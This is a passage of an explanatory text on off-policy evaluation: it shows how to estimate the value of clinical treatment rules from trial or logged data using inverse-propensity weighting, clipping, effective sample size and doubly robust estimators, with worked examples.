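# Judging learned treatment rules from past outcomes: pooled trials, and the logs of deployed AI systems

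## What it means to judge a treatment rule from treatments already given

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how patients would fare under a treatment rule, using the records of patients whose treatments were chosen in some other way. A treatment rule is a function that assigns a treatment to each patient from recorded characteristics such as age, symptoms and medical history. It can be as simple as a line in a guideline, or the output of a model trained on old clinical trials. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a policy, hence the name. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the usual reason for using these methods, which is that randomised trials are the ideal way to test a new way of treating patients but are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical.

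Much of the data needed to judge a treatment rule is missing. Each patient's record shows the outcome of only one treatment, so it shows how the patient fares under the rule only if the rule would have chosen that treatment. Otherwise, the relevant outcome never happened, and longer follow-up can't supply it.

### Potential outcomes and the value of a rule

Statisticians describe the gap with potential outcomes. If a patient could receive drug A or drug B, Y(A) is the outcome the patient would have on A, and Y(B) is the outcome on B. We see only the outcome for the drug the patient receives. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Whether the transplant killed Zeus depends on whether he would have lived without it, which no one can observe.

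Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and credited Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, with first applying potential outcomes to the study of causation. Holland also described a statistical solution. Patients who received A provide information about the population average of Y(A), and patients who received B provide information about the population average of Y(B), so one can estimate the average effect without knowing the effect on any one patient.

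Off-policy evaluation takes that way out. Write X for a patient's recorded characteristics and π for the rule, so that π(X) is the treatment the rule assigns. The value of the rule is

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))],

the average outcome that a stated population would have if every patient were treated as the rule says. The definition covers dull rules too, such as "give everyone A". The effect that an ordinary trial reports is the difference between the values of two such rules, as the online tutorial *Policy Evaluation I* points out.

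Judging a treatment rule by its average outcome is appealing partly because it is a modest goal. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) studied hospital patients with acute heart failure who then developed kidney injury, a group for whom doctors disagree about the right dose of diuretics. They argue that nobody can hope to estimate the true effect for every one of these patients, but that where guidelines are unclear, a system can still do good if following it would improve the average outcome over current practice.

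The logging process is whatever decided the treatments in the records, such as a trial's randomisation or clinicians' choices. The propensity is the probability that a patient with given characteristics received a given treatment under that process. In a trial that tosses a fair coin between two drugs, every propensity is one half. In hospital records, the propensities reflect clinical habit, and the analyst usually has to estimate them. Software logs also depend on how the system made its choices. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2019) observe in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* that a news recommender's logs hold readers' responses only to the articles it presented, and over-represent the articles it favoured.

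### Three conditions

Records like these reveal the value of a rule only under three conditions.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the named treatment would produce if the rule assigned it. This condition fails when one label covers several different treatments. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials of the same operation, with identical patients and identical protocols that don't specify how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, the experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients are assigned to surgeons without regard to risk, and many of the high-risk patients die. Knowing that patients had the operation therefore predicts little about outcomes at a third hospital without knowing who operates there. The potential-outcome notation also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect other patients' outcomes,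 which can fail with contagious diseases.

Unconfoundedness means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment given is unrelated to how they would have fared under each treatment. In an example from Hernán and Robins, heart transplants make no difference to the risk of death but look harmful because doctors tend to give scarce hearts to the sickest patients. Of 20 people, 13 receive a transplant, and seven of them die (54%), against three of the seven without one (43%). Nine of the 13 transplant patients were in critical condition, against three of the other seven. Among critical patients, two thirds die whether or not they receive a transplant, and among the rest, a quarter die either way.

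That conclusion holds only if no factor besides severity influenced both the doctors' choices and survival. Suppose the doctors also preferred to treat non-smokers, and nobody recorded who smoked. Comparing patients within severity groups would then also mislead, and no test on the recorded data could reveal this. More data of the same kind would not help, because hidden confounding can leave a bias that persists however large the sample grows, as Gutman and colleagues stress.

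Overlap means that every treatment the rule might choose had a propensity above zero for that kind of patient. If doctors transplant a heart into every critically ill patient, the records can't show what happens to such patients without a transplant. Analysts therefore can't use these records to evaluate a rule that withholds transplants from critically ill patients, but they can evaluate one that gives all of them transplants, because overlap depends on the rule as well as the data. Analysts can look for failures of overlap by counting which patients received which treatments, but they have no such check for unconfoundedness.

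A randomised trial meets all three conditions by design. The investigators specify each treatment in detail in the protocol, assign patients to A or B by chance alone, and set every assignment probability above zero. Hernán and Robins make this guarantee for an ideal trial, in which everyone takes the assigned treatment and nobody drops out. In practice, some patients stop taking their pills, often for reasons related to their health. Randomisation still protects against confounding when patients are compared by the treatment they were assigned (an intention-to-treat analysis), but not when they are compared by the treatment they actually took. *Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial*, a study of how long British blood donors should wait between donations, accordingly claims no unmeasured confounding only for the assigned treatment. Overlap is also guaranteed only for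 the treatments the trial compared and the kinds of patient it admitted.

### A trial of two drugs

In a hypothetical trial, investigators enrol 400 people with depression, 200 who are anxious and 200 who are not. Within each group, they randomly assign half to drug A and half to drug B. The outcome is remission, meaning that symptoms have almost disappeared.

| Patients | Remission on A | Remission on B |
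|---|---|---|
| 200 anxious | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 200 non-anxious | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The rule under evaluation gives A to the anxious patients and B to the rest. We assume that someone wrote it down before seeing the results, and we ignore sampling error. Because the 100 anxious patients who received A were chosen at random, their 40% remission rate is an estimate of the rate if all 200 anxious patients had received A. Likewise, 60% is the estimate for all the non-anxious patients on B. Each group is half the population, so the value of the rule is ½ × 40% + ½ × 60% = 50%.

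The same calculation gives 45% for A to everyone, 40% for B to everyone, and 42.5% for random allocation. The rule's five-point advantage over A to everyone comes entirely from the non-anxious patients, since both rules give A to anxious patients. Switching the non-anxious patients from A to B gains ten points among them, which is five points overall because they are half the population.

A shortcut is to look only at the patients for whom the coin agreed with the rule. There were 200 of them among the 400, and 100 recovered. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) recommends this comparison for judging a rule from an existing trial. It works directly here because every patient had the same chance of receiving the treatment that the rule would choose. Where those chances differ, the analyst has to weight the patients.

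These figures are all for a population in which half the patients are anxious. In a clinic where 80% are anxious and the remission rates are the same, the value would be 44% for the rule and 42% for giving everyone A. The rule's lead would shrink from five points to two.

### Why accuracy is not value

Developers usually report how well a model predicts outcomes, which is different from the value of the treatment rule it implies. A model can predict accurately and still imply a poor rule.

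A model of the two-drug trial that uses anxiety but ignores treatment predicts remission for 30% of anxious patients and 55% of the others, and both forecasts match what happened in the trial. But it makes the same forecast for a patient on A as on B, so it can't show which drug helps which patients. Using it to choose a drug would mean choosing at random, which has a value of 42.5%, worse than giving everyone A.

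*Predicting Optimal Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy or Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Depressed Individuals* separates prognostic factors, which predict who will do well on a given treatment, from prescriptive factors, which predict which treatment will suit a given patient better. *The Personalized Advantage Index* lists both kinds from a trial of antidepressant medication against cognitive behavioural therapy. Age was prognostic because older patients did worse on either treatment. Being married or living with a partner was prescriptive because it favoured the therapy over medication. In the invented trial, anxiety is both, because anxious patients recover less often overall and are the ones who do better on A.

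Even among models that include treatment, the one that predicts outcomes best may be worse at predicting who benefits from treatment. In *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023) simulated a randomised trial of 1,000 patients, so they knew each patient's true benefit, which can't be observed in a real trial. They then fitted two deliberately imperfect regression models. The model with more predictors explained 33% of the variance in outcomes, against 26% for the other, but only 32% of the variance in treatment benefit, against 95%. It left out an interaction between treatment and one patient characteristic, and that interaction accounted for much of the variation in benefit.

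Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, show the same mismatch without sampling error. In their example, a single characteristic X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a coin flip assigns treatment +1 or −1, and the average outcome is (X − ⅓)² times the treatment. Treatment +1 is therefore never worse, and giving it to everyone has a value of 4/9, about 0.44. If the model fitted to the outcome makes the treatment effect a straight line in X, the line with the smallest prediction error is 4/9 − ⅔X, which is negative when X is above ⅔. The resulting rule gives those patients the wrong treatment, and its value falls to 29/81, about 0.36. A flat line at 4/9 predicts outcomes less well but gives everyone treatment +1, which is the best possible rule.

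An outcome model close enough to the truth must still yield a good treatment rule. Qian and Murphy also show that if every propensity is at least 1/S, a rule derived from an outcome model falls short of the best possible value by at most 2√S times the square root of the model's excess prediction error, meaning its error beyond that of the true average outcomes. But the models people have are flawed, and the bound doesn't imply that the more accurate of two flawed models yields the better rule.

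Predicting risk is enough for some decisions. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes a choice between watching a patient and treating aggressively, where the aggressive treatment always prevents the disease. The right choice then depends only on whether the patient's probability of illness exceeds a known threshold. Choosing between two antidepressants can't be reduced to a risk threshold in this way. The paper criticizes clinical researchers for normally treating prediction as an end in itself, regardless of the decision it is meant to inform.

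The habit can hurt patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. A clinician who sees the prediction might withhold palliative radiotherapy, thinking these patients will not live long enough to benefit, and so deny it to the patients it would have helped most. They then die early, as the model predicted, so the model still appears accurate when it is checked again.

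### Two sources of records

Developers who want to evaluate a rule for choosing among many treatments can rarely find one trial that is large enough or that compared all of them, so they commonly pool trials. *Analysis of Features Selected by a Deep Learning Model*, for instance, combines two antidepressant trials, STAR\*D and CO-MED, to cover four treatments. Each trial may have randomised its own patients among its own treatments, but nobody randomised patients between the trials, so the guarantees of a single trial do not automatically apply to the pooled data.

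The other source is the logs of a recommendation system already in use. These logs can grow far larger than any trial, and they come from the patients the system serves. The clinician sees a recommendation, follows or overrides it, and records what happened, so the system being evaluated is part of the process that produces the logs.

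## Weighting patients by how likely their treatment was

When patients had different chances of receiving the treatment the rule recommends, the analyst has to weight each patient who did receive it (a matched patient) by one over that chance (the propensity). A patient who had a one in four chance of receiving the recommended drug counts four times, representing themselves and three similar patients who received something else.

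With n patients, the inverse-propensity estimator is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} Yᵢ / e(Aᵢ|Xᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the treatment patient i received, Yᵢ is the outcome, and e(Aᵢ|Xᵢ) is the propensity of that treatment. The term 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} equals 1 if the treatment matches the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so each patient's weight is either zero or one over the propensity. In the two-drug trial every propensity is ½, so every matched patient has a weight of 2. The 40 remissions among anxious patients on A count as 80, the 60 among the others on B count as 120, and the estimate is (80 + 120)/400 = 50%.

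The idea comes from survey sampling. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) credits it to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), who used it to estimate population totals from surveys in which some people were more likely to be sampled than others. *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024) cites Precup and colleagues (2000) for its use in machine learning.

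### Why the weighting works

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that if someone collected the data many times, the estimates would average out to the rule's true value. If the patients are a random sample of the stated population, it is enough to show that a single patient's term has an expected value of V(π).

1. If A = π(X), the recorded outcome Y is the potential outcome Y(π(X)). This step uses consistency. The term becomes 1{A = π(X)} Y(π(X)) / e(π(X)|X).
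2. Among patients with the same X, receiving the recommended treatment is unrelated to Y(π(X)). This step uses unconfoundedness. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, P(A = π(X)|X) × E[Y(π(X))|X] / e(π(X)|X).
3. P(A = π(X)|X) is the propensity e(π(X)|X), so the two cancel, provided they are not zero. This step uses overlap. What remains is E[Y(π(X))|X].
4. Averaging over all patients gives E[Y(π(X))], which is V(π).

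If overlap fails for some kind of patient, no patient of that kind received the treatment the rule recommends, so their terms are all zero. This has the same effect on the estimate as if none of them had recovered.

The proof works for any rule that was fixed beforehand, regardless of its quality or source. Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman meets causal machine learning*, stress this in their version for a randomised trial of two treatments, where the rule may come from any algorithm or from a rule of thumb. The proof also requires the true propensities.

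### Averaging only the matched patients

Suppose the investigators in the two-drug trial had suspected that A suits anxious patients and given it to them with probability 0.8, while still tossing a fair coin for everyone else. The remission rates on each drug stay the same.

| Patients treated as the rule says | Number | Remissions | Propensity | Weight | Weighted remissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
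| Anxious, on A | 160 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 80 |
| Non-anxious, on B | 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 2 | 120 |

Of the 260 matched patients, 124 (47.7%) recovered. The weighted estimate is still 200/400 = 50%. The plain average is lower because anxious patients make up 62% of the matched patients but half of the population, and they recover less often under the rule.

In a large sample, the plain average equals the rule's value plus an error of Cov(e, m)/E[e], where e is a patient's probability of receiving the recommended treatment and m is the average outcome under the rule for patients of that kind. The covariance, Cov, is positive when e and m rise together. In this example, the error is −0.015/0.65, so the plain average is 2.3 percentage points too low. The error is zero if everyone has the same chance of receiving the recommended treatment, or if that chance is unrelated to how well patients do under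 the rule.

Ordinary randomisation doesn't guarantee either. If a trial assigns two thirds of all patients to A, whatever their characteristics, patients for whom the rule recommends A are twice as likely to get the recommended treatment as patients for whom it recommends B. With the remission rates above, the plain average would be 46.7%.

Psychiatric researchers have often judged treatment-selection models by comparing "lucky" patients, who happened to get the treatment the model favours, with "unlucky" ones, who did not. *The Personalized Advantage Index*, an early example, made this comparison in 154 depressed patients. The lucky ones finished 1.78 points lower (better) on a standard symptom scale, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Among the 92 patients for whom the model predicted a benefit of at least three points, the difference was 3.58 points (p = 0.006). But the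 trial had assigned 120 patients to medication and 60 to cognitive behavioural therapy, so patients for whom the model favoured medication were about twice as likely to be lucky as those for whom it favoured therapy. If they also tended to recover better or worse than the rest, the difference between lucky and unlucky patients partly reflected that tendency.

Even if treatments were allocated equally, comparing lucky with unlucky patients would measure the rule against its opposite, which no clinic plans to follow. In the original fair-coin trial, 50% of the lucky patients and 35% of the unlucky ones recovered, a gap of 15 points, but the rule beats giving everyone A by only five points. Giving everyone A would also look good on this test, at 45% against 40%, although it involves no personalisation.

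*Individual Prediction of Optimal Treatment Allocation Between Electroconvulsive Therapy or Ketamine* illustrates the difficulty. The model favoured ketamine for 73% of the patients who had received ketamine, but favoured electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) for only 26% of those who had received ECT. As a result, about three quarters of the lucky group, who had received the treatment the model favoured, were ketamine patients, and about three quarters of the unlucky group, who had not, were ECT patients. Depression scores averaged 10.59 in the lucky group and 11.22 in the unlucky group, which was not a significant difference. Any difference would largely have been between ketamine patients and ECT patients.

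Trials that treat patients in stages often have unequal treatment probabilities by design. Suppose investigators randomise patients between two drugs, keep those who respond on the same drug, and randomise the others between two further treatments. To evaluate the plan "start with A, and switch to C if it fails", an analyst can use everyone who responded to A but only half of those who didn't. *Inverse probability weighted estimation of dynamic treatment regimen means* explains that a simple average of these patients' outcomes over-represents responders, and that giving non-responders double weight corrects this. The propensity of a sequence of treatments is the product of the probabilities at each stage, here ½ for responders and ¼ for non-responders, so the weights are the inverses, 2 and 4.

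### Ten treatments and 900 patients

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. Suppose a trial randomises patients equally among ten drugs. For any fixed rule, about one patient in ten will have received the drug it recommends, and only those patients' outcomes count toward the estimate. In a test set of 900, that is about 90 patients. If half of them reach remission, the standard error of their remission rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/90), or 5.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about ten points in each direction. Reducing the standard error to one point would require 2,500 such patients, and therefore a test set of about 25,000.

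The estimator as written above has an even larger standard error, 7.3 points, because the number of matched patients also varies by chance. If 100 patients match instead of 90, and 50 of them go into remission, the estimate is 50 × 10/900 = 55.6%, even though the remission rate among matched patients is 50%.

The self-normalised estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

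V̂(π) = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1{Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / e(Aᵢ|Xᵢ).

The self-normalised estimator gives 50% in the case just described. Because it is a weighted average of real outcomes, it can't go above 100% or below zero, whereas the plain version can exceed 100%. Machine learning researchers usually credit it to Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), and statisticians call it a Hájek estimator. Its random denominator introduces a small bias, but Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, note that this bias vanishes as the sample grows, because the average weight approaches 1. When all the propensities are equal, the weights cancel and the formula reduces to the plain average of the matched patients. Analysts go wrong when they use that average where the propensities differ.

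Li and Imai found another problem with the plain version. Adding a constant to every patient's outcome changes the variance of the estimate, when it should only shift the estimate by that constant. This happens because unmatched patients still contribute zero. In the ten-drug trial, scoring remission as +½ and non-remission as −½, then adding ½ back to the estimate, cuts the standard error from 7.3 points to 5.3.

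Li and Imai show that, for some measures of a rule's performance, analysing an existing trial gives a more precise estimate than running a new trial that randomly assigns some patients to be treated by the rule.

### Large weights and the effective sample size

Matched patients are worth less when their weights are unequal. The effective sample size, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

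(Σw)² / Σw²,

the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. With equal weights it is simply the number of matched patients. For the trial that gave anxious patients A with probability 0.8, it is 400²/650 = 246, a small loss from 260.

The loss grows quickly when some propensities are small. Suppose the records come from a clinic where doctors gave A to 80% of anxious patients and 95% of the others. Only 10 of the 200 non-anxious patients received B, so each has a weight of 20. If six of them recover, the estimate is still 50%. But the 170 matched patients have an effective sample size of only 38, and a seventh recovery among the ten would raise the estimate to 55%.

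Weighting can work much worse in real registries. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated learned rules for choosing blood-thinning treatment after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients at 20 Korean hospitals. Doctors gave one of six strategies to 59% of patients and another to 1.7%, and each patient's care involved two decisions. After weighting, the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the registry, and Rhee ruled out the method.

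Effective sample size also collapses outside medicine as a rule's choices differ more from those of the process that produced the data. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) concerns systems in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the best. At N = 1, the effective sample size was all 3,973 test problems. It fell to about 25 at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512.

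Overlap, which requires only that propensities be above zero, therefore makes an estimate unbiased but not necessarily useful. If propensities can come arbitrarily close to zero, the variance can even be infinite. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for preventing this, called strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie between some fixed δ and 1 − δ. Weighting then multiplies the outcome's variance by at most 1/δ.

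A large effective sample size does not guarantee a correct answer, because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread. Ignoring the weights in the 0.8 example raises the effective sample size from 246 to 260 but gives the wrong estimate of 47.7%. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) reports the same problem in a simulation. As overlap worsened, the effective sample size fell from 899 to 644 under a conventional weighting method and from 828 to 134 under the paper's own method. Yet the conventional method's typical error was 25% to 47% larger, because its weights corrected too little.

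### Clipping

To limit the effect of large weights, analysts often clip them, replacing any weight above a threshold M with M. Clipping makes the estimate less variable but biased, because the patients whose weights were reduced now represent fewer people than they should.

In the clinic example, M = 10 halves the weight of the ten non-anxious patients on B. The plain estimate drops from 50% to (80 + 60)/400 = 35%. The self-normalised estimate falls less, to 140/300 = 46.7%, but its effective sample size rises from 38 to 72, and a seventh recovery would now move it by 3.3 points instead of five. Setting M = 1.25 would make every weight equal and return the self-normalised estimate to the lucky patients' average, 41.2%.

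Another way to clip is to raise every propensity below some threshold τ to τ, which is equivalent here when τ = 1/M. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that this loses information, because two treatments with very different propensities, both below τ, end up with the same one. It also warns that results are sensitive to τ and that a good value is hard to find.

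Ionides (2008) suggested the square root of the sample size. For the clinic's 400 patients that is 20, which would leave the weights alone. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, derive a threshold by minimising a bound on the mean squared error. Their version discards the weighted part of the estimate for patients above the threshold and relies on an outcome model for them. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the part of the bound that depends on the threshold τ is

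P(1/e > τ)² + (2/N) E[1{A = π(X)} / e² × 1{1/e ≤ τ}],

where e is the propensity of the recommended treatment and N is the number of patients. The bias term is the squared share of patients above the threshold, and it doesn't shrink with more data. The variance term does. In the clinic, discarding the weights of 20 would add 0.25 to the bound through bias, while keeping them adds 0.05 through variance, so the formula keeps them. It would discard them only if the clinic had fewer than 80 patients.

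The effect of the clipping threshold depends on how extreme the weights are. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of online advertising, simulated seven levels of overlap with 50 runs at each. Thresholds of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another at every level. Where the effective sample size was between 20% and 40% of the data, all three reduced the error by 4.1 to 8.2 points compared with no weighting. Clipping at 1 defeated the purpose of weighting because it removed all the up-weighting.

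### Choosing an estimator from the data

A developer can't directly measure which estimator or threshold is most accurate, because the rule's true value is unknown. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) substitute an unbiased estimate for the true value. They split the records in two, apply a candidate estimator to one part and an unbiased estimator, such as the inverse-propensity estimator, to the other, and score the candidate by the squared difference between the results. They repeat this for ten random splits and choose the candidate whose average score plus one standard error is lowest. Adding the standard error makes them less likely to choose a candidate that scored well by luck.

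To test this, they turned nine classification datasets into decision problems where the right answers, and so the true values, were known. Over 500 runs, the method avoided the worst of three basic estimators and did better on average than two earlier selection methods. They then tuned clipping thresholds and similar settings under 90 combinations of dataset, logging process and rule. Formulas from theory, such as Ionides's square root, generally did best where they existed. Cross-validation often matched them, and it also works for the many estimators that have no such formula. But its benchmark comes from the same records, so if a few patients dominate the weights, repeatedly splitting the data does not add more patients like them.

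### When to trust the answer

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested whether an analyst can tell in advance that an estimate will be bad. The rules tested treat a fixed fraction of people, those with the highest predicted benefit. Li built artificial logs from five datasets, so that the propensities were known exactly and each rule had a reference value. An estimate counted as a failure if its bias exceeded 10% of that value.

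The most important property of the logging process was how often it chose the same treatment as the rule. When it used the same benefit scores as the rule, the median effective sample size was 56% of the log and the inverse-propensity estimator failed in 8% of cases. The figures were 42% and 13% when it used another model's scores, and 19% and 32% when it used unrelated scores. These failures occurred even though no weight could exceed 50. Clipping made no difference under that cap, but when Li allowed propensities as low as 0.005, and so weights up to 200, it reduced the median error from 0.111 to 0.090 of the reference value. Self-normalising helped under the cap as well, reducing the median error from 0.057 to 0.042 on the datasets with exact answers.

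The effective sample size was a useful warning across logs. When a failed case was paired with a sound one, the failed case had the lower effective sample size about 85% of the time. In a separate set of simulations, 52% of the cases flagged by a warning rule failed, compared with 7% of the rest. But most analysts have only one log, and within a single log the effective sample size was nearly useless for telling which treatment rules' estimates to trust. Its correlation with the error had the expected sign in only 58% of logs.

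All of this assumes that the analyst knows the propensities, as in a trial. When clinicians chose the treatments, the analyst has to estimate them, and estimating them did more harm than anything else Li tried. The failure rate of the inverse-propensity estimator rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the propensity model. Li cautions that the artificial logging processes were hard to model and that simpler real ones would be easier.

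Spear and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to divide each patient's weight by the average weight of similar patients, because the average should be close to 1 among patients of every kind, not only overall. On ten datasets, this usually beat the ordinary self-normalised estimator when the propensities were wrong and matched it when they were right, but it did worse when outcomes were continuous instead of yes or no.

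When the propensities are wrong, the effective sample size can also fail to reveal an inaccurate estimate. In one of Li's tests, the analyst assumed that everyone had the same chance of treatment. All the matched patients then had nearly equal weights, so the effective sample size mostly reflected the number of matched patients. That number was highest where the true propensities were most extreme, so the estimates with the largest effective sample sizes were the least accurate. Their median error was 0.349 in the top quarter by effective sample size and 0.037 in the bottom quarter.

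## Adding an outcome model: the doubly robust estimator

Weighting uses only the outcomes of matched patients. In the ten-drug trial it discards about 810 of the 900 outcomes, although those patients also provide information about who recovers and on which drug. The direct method can use all of them. The analyst fits an outcome model, which predicts the average outcome m̂(x, a) for patients with characteristics x on treatment a, and averages its predictions for the treatments the rule would choose:

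V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ m̂(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)).

This needs no propensities or weights, so a few patients on a rare treatment can't dominate the estimate through very large weights. However, the estimate is only as accurate as the model's predictions of outcomes.

Suppose an analyst fits a deliberately poor model to the fair-coin trial of two drugs. The model leaves out anxiety and predicts the overall remission rate on each drug, 45% for A and 40% for B. The rule gives A to the anxious half of patients and B to the rest, so the direct method estimates the rule's value at 42.5% instead of 50%. The same method estimates the value of giving everyone A at 45%, so the rule looks 2.5 points worse than that alternative when it is five points better.

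A larger trial wouldn't help, because the model would still ignore anxiety. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, simulated an equivalent problem, estimating a population average when about half the outcomes are missing. When the outcome model had the wrong form, the direct method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true average in 87.5% of samples of 200 people, but in only 82.1% of samples of 1,000. Coverage fell because the intervals narrowed as the samples grew, while the bias remained.

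Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts usually fit the outcome model without considering the rule, so it may be most accurate for patients who don't matter to the rule's value. In the clinic where doctors gave A to 80% of anxious patients and 95% of the others, 40 of the 50 patients on B were anxious. With the same remission rates as in the trial, a model that ignores anxiety would predict 28% remission on B. That figure mostly reflects anxious patients, but the rule gives B only to non-anxious patients, whose remission rate on B is 60%. As a result, the direct estimate falls to 36.7%.

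### Correcting the predictions with real outcomes

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the matched patients to measure how far off they are:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ m̂(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ].

The residual, Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ), is the difference between a patient's outcome and the prediction. The weights wᵢ are the same as in the inverse-propensity estimator, so only matched patients contribute a correction.

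In the two-drug trial with the poor model, the corrections are:

| Matched patients | Predicted remission | Actual remission | Average residual | Weight | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 anxious, on A | 45% | 40% | −0.05 | 2 | −10 |
| 100 non-anxious, on B | 40% | 60% | +0.20 | 2 | +40 |

The sum is 30, and dividing it by all 400 patients gives a correction of 7.5 percentage points. Adding this to the direct method's 42.5% gives the right answer, 50%.

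The direct method and the inverse-propensity estimator are both special cases of the doubly robust estimator. It reduces to the direct method when every weight is zero and to the inverse-propensity estimator when every prediction is zero. The ±½ scoring of remission in the ten-drug trial is also a special case, in which the outcome model predicts a 50% chance of remission for everyone.

Dudík and colleagues compared the three estimators on nine classification datasets where they knew the right answers, simulating the log 500 times for each dataset. They used the true propensities and a simple linear outcome model. The direct method was badly biased. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighting estimates.

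### The bias is a product of two errors

Consider patients who all have the same recorded characteristics. Let e be their true propensity for the treatment the rule recommends, and ê the propensity the analyst uses. Let m be their true average outcome on that treatment, and m̂ the model's prediction. A fraction e of them are matched, each with a weight of 1/ê. By consistency and unconfoundedness, their average residual is m − m̂. The average contribution of these patients to the estimate is therefore

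m̂ + (e/ê)(m − m̂).

Subtracting the true value m and averaging over all kinds of patient gives the bias:

E[(m̂ − m)(1 − e/ê)].

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent formula in *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*. The bias disappears if the model is right, because m̂ − m is then zero for everyone, or if the propensities are right, because 1 − e/ê is then zero for everyone. This is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

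In a randomised trial the investigators know the propensities, so the bias is zero however poor the model is, provided that the analyst fixed the predictions without using the outcomes of the patients being scored. The model then affects only precision. When the analyst has to estimate the propensities, the bias depends on the product of the model's error and the error in the propensities. Suppose the true remission rate under the rule is 50%, and for every patient the model is off by ten percentage points and e/ê is 0.9 instead of 1. The direct method is then off by ten points, weighting by five, and the doubly robust estimator by one.

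### A confidence interval from per-patient scores

The expression in square brackets in the estimator is a score for one patient, φᵢ. The estimate is the average score, and its standard error comes from how much the scores vary:

SE = √[ (1/n²) Σ (φᵢ − V̂)² ].

A 95% confidence interval is V̂ ± 1.96 SE. In the two-drug trial with the poor model, the scores are:

| Patients | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
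| Anxious, on A, remission | 40 | 0.45 + 2 × 0.55 = 1.55 |
| Anxious, on A, no remission | 60 | 0.45 − 2 × 0.45 = −0.45 |
| Anxious, on B | 100 | 0.45 |
| Non-anxious, on B, remission | 60 | 0.40 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.60 |
| Non-anxious, on B, no remission | 40 | 0.40 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.40 |
| Non-anxious, on A | 100 | 0.40 |

A single score can be above 1 or below 0, since only the average estimates a remission rate. The average is 0.50 with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 43% to 57%. Plain weighting gives a standard error of 4.3 points. Although the outcome model used here is poor, a perfect one would only reduce the standard error to 3.5 points.

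The variance formula of Dudík and colleagues explains why. With known propensities, n times the variance of the estimate is

Var(m) + E[σ²/e] + E[(m̂ − m)² (1 − e)/e],

where σ² is the variance of outcomes among patients with the same characteristics on the recommended treatment. Here the terms are 0.01, 0.48 and 0.02. Only the last depends on the model, and with no model it would be 0.26. The middle term reflects the fact that some patients recover and others like them don't, and a better prediction of the average can't remove it.

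This limits how much an outcome model can help in a trial with many treatments. In the ten-drug trial, predicting a 50% chance of remission for everyone gives a standard error of 5.3 points. A model that correctly split patients into one half with a 30% chance of remission under the rule and another half with a 70% chance would be impressive, but it would lower the standard error only to 4.9 points.

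The interval also depends on conditions listed in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Overlap must be adequate, and the scores must have finite variance. The analyst must use cross-fitting, which scores each patient with models fitted to other patients. The product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, because the standard error shrinks at that rate and a bias of similar size would shift the interval away from the true value. *Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* (2026), a paper on spillover effects within pairs of people, derives the same product formula and cautions that the formula alone doesn't establish that the product shrinks this fast.

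Nordland and Holst (2026), in *Policy Learning with the polle Package*, note that the condition can be met even if each model's error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4), much slower than 1/√n. This lets analysts use flexible machine-learning models that converge slowly.

### When both models are wrong

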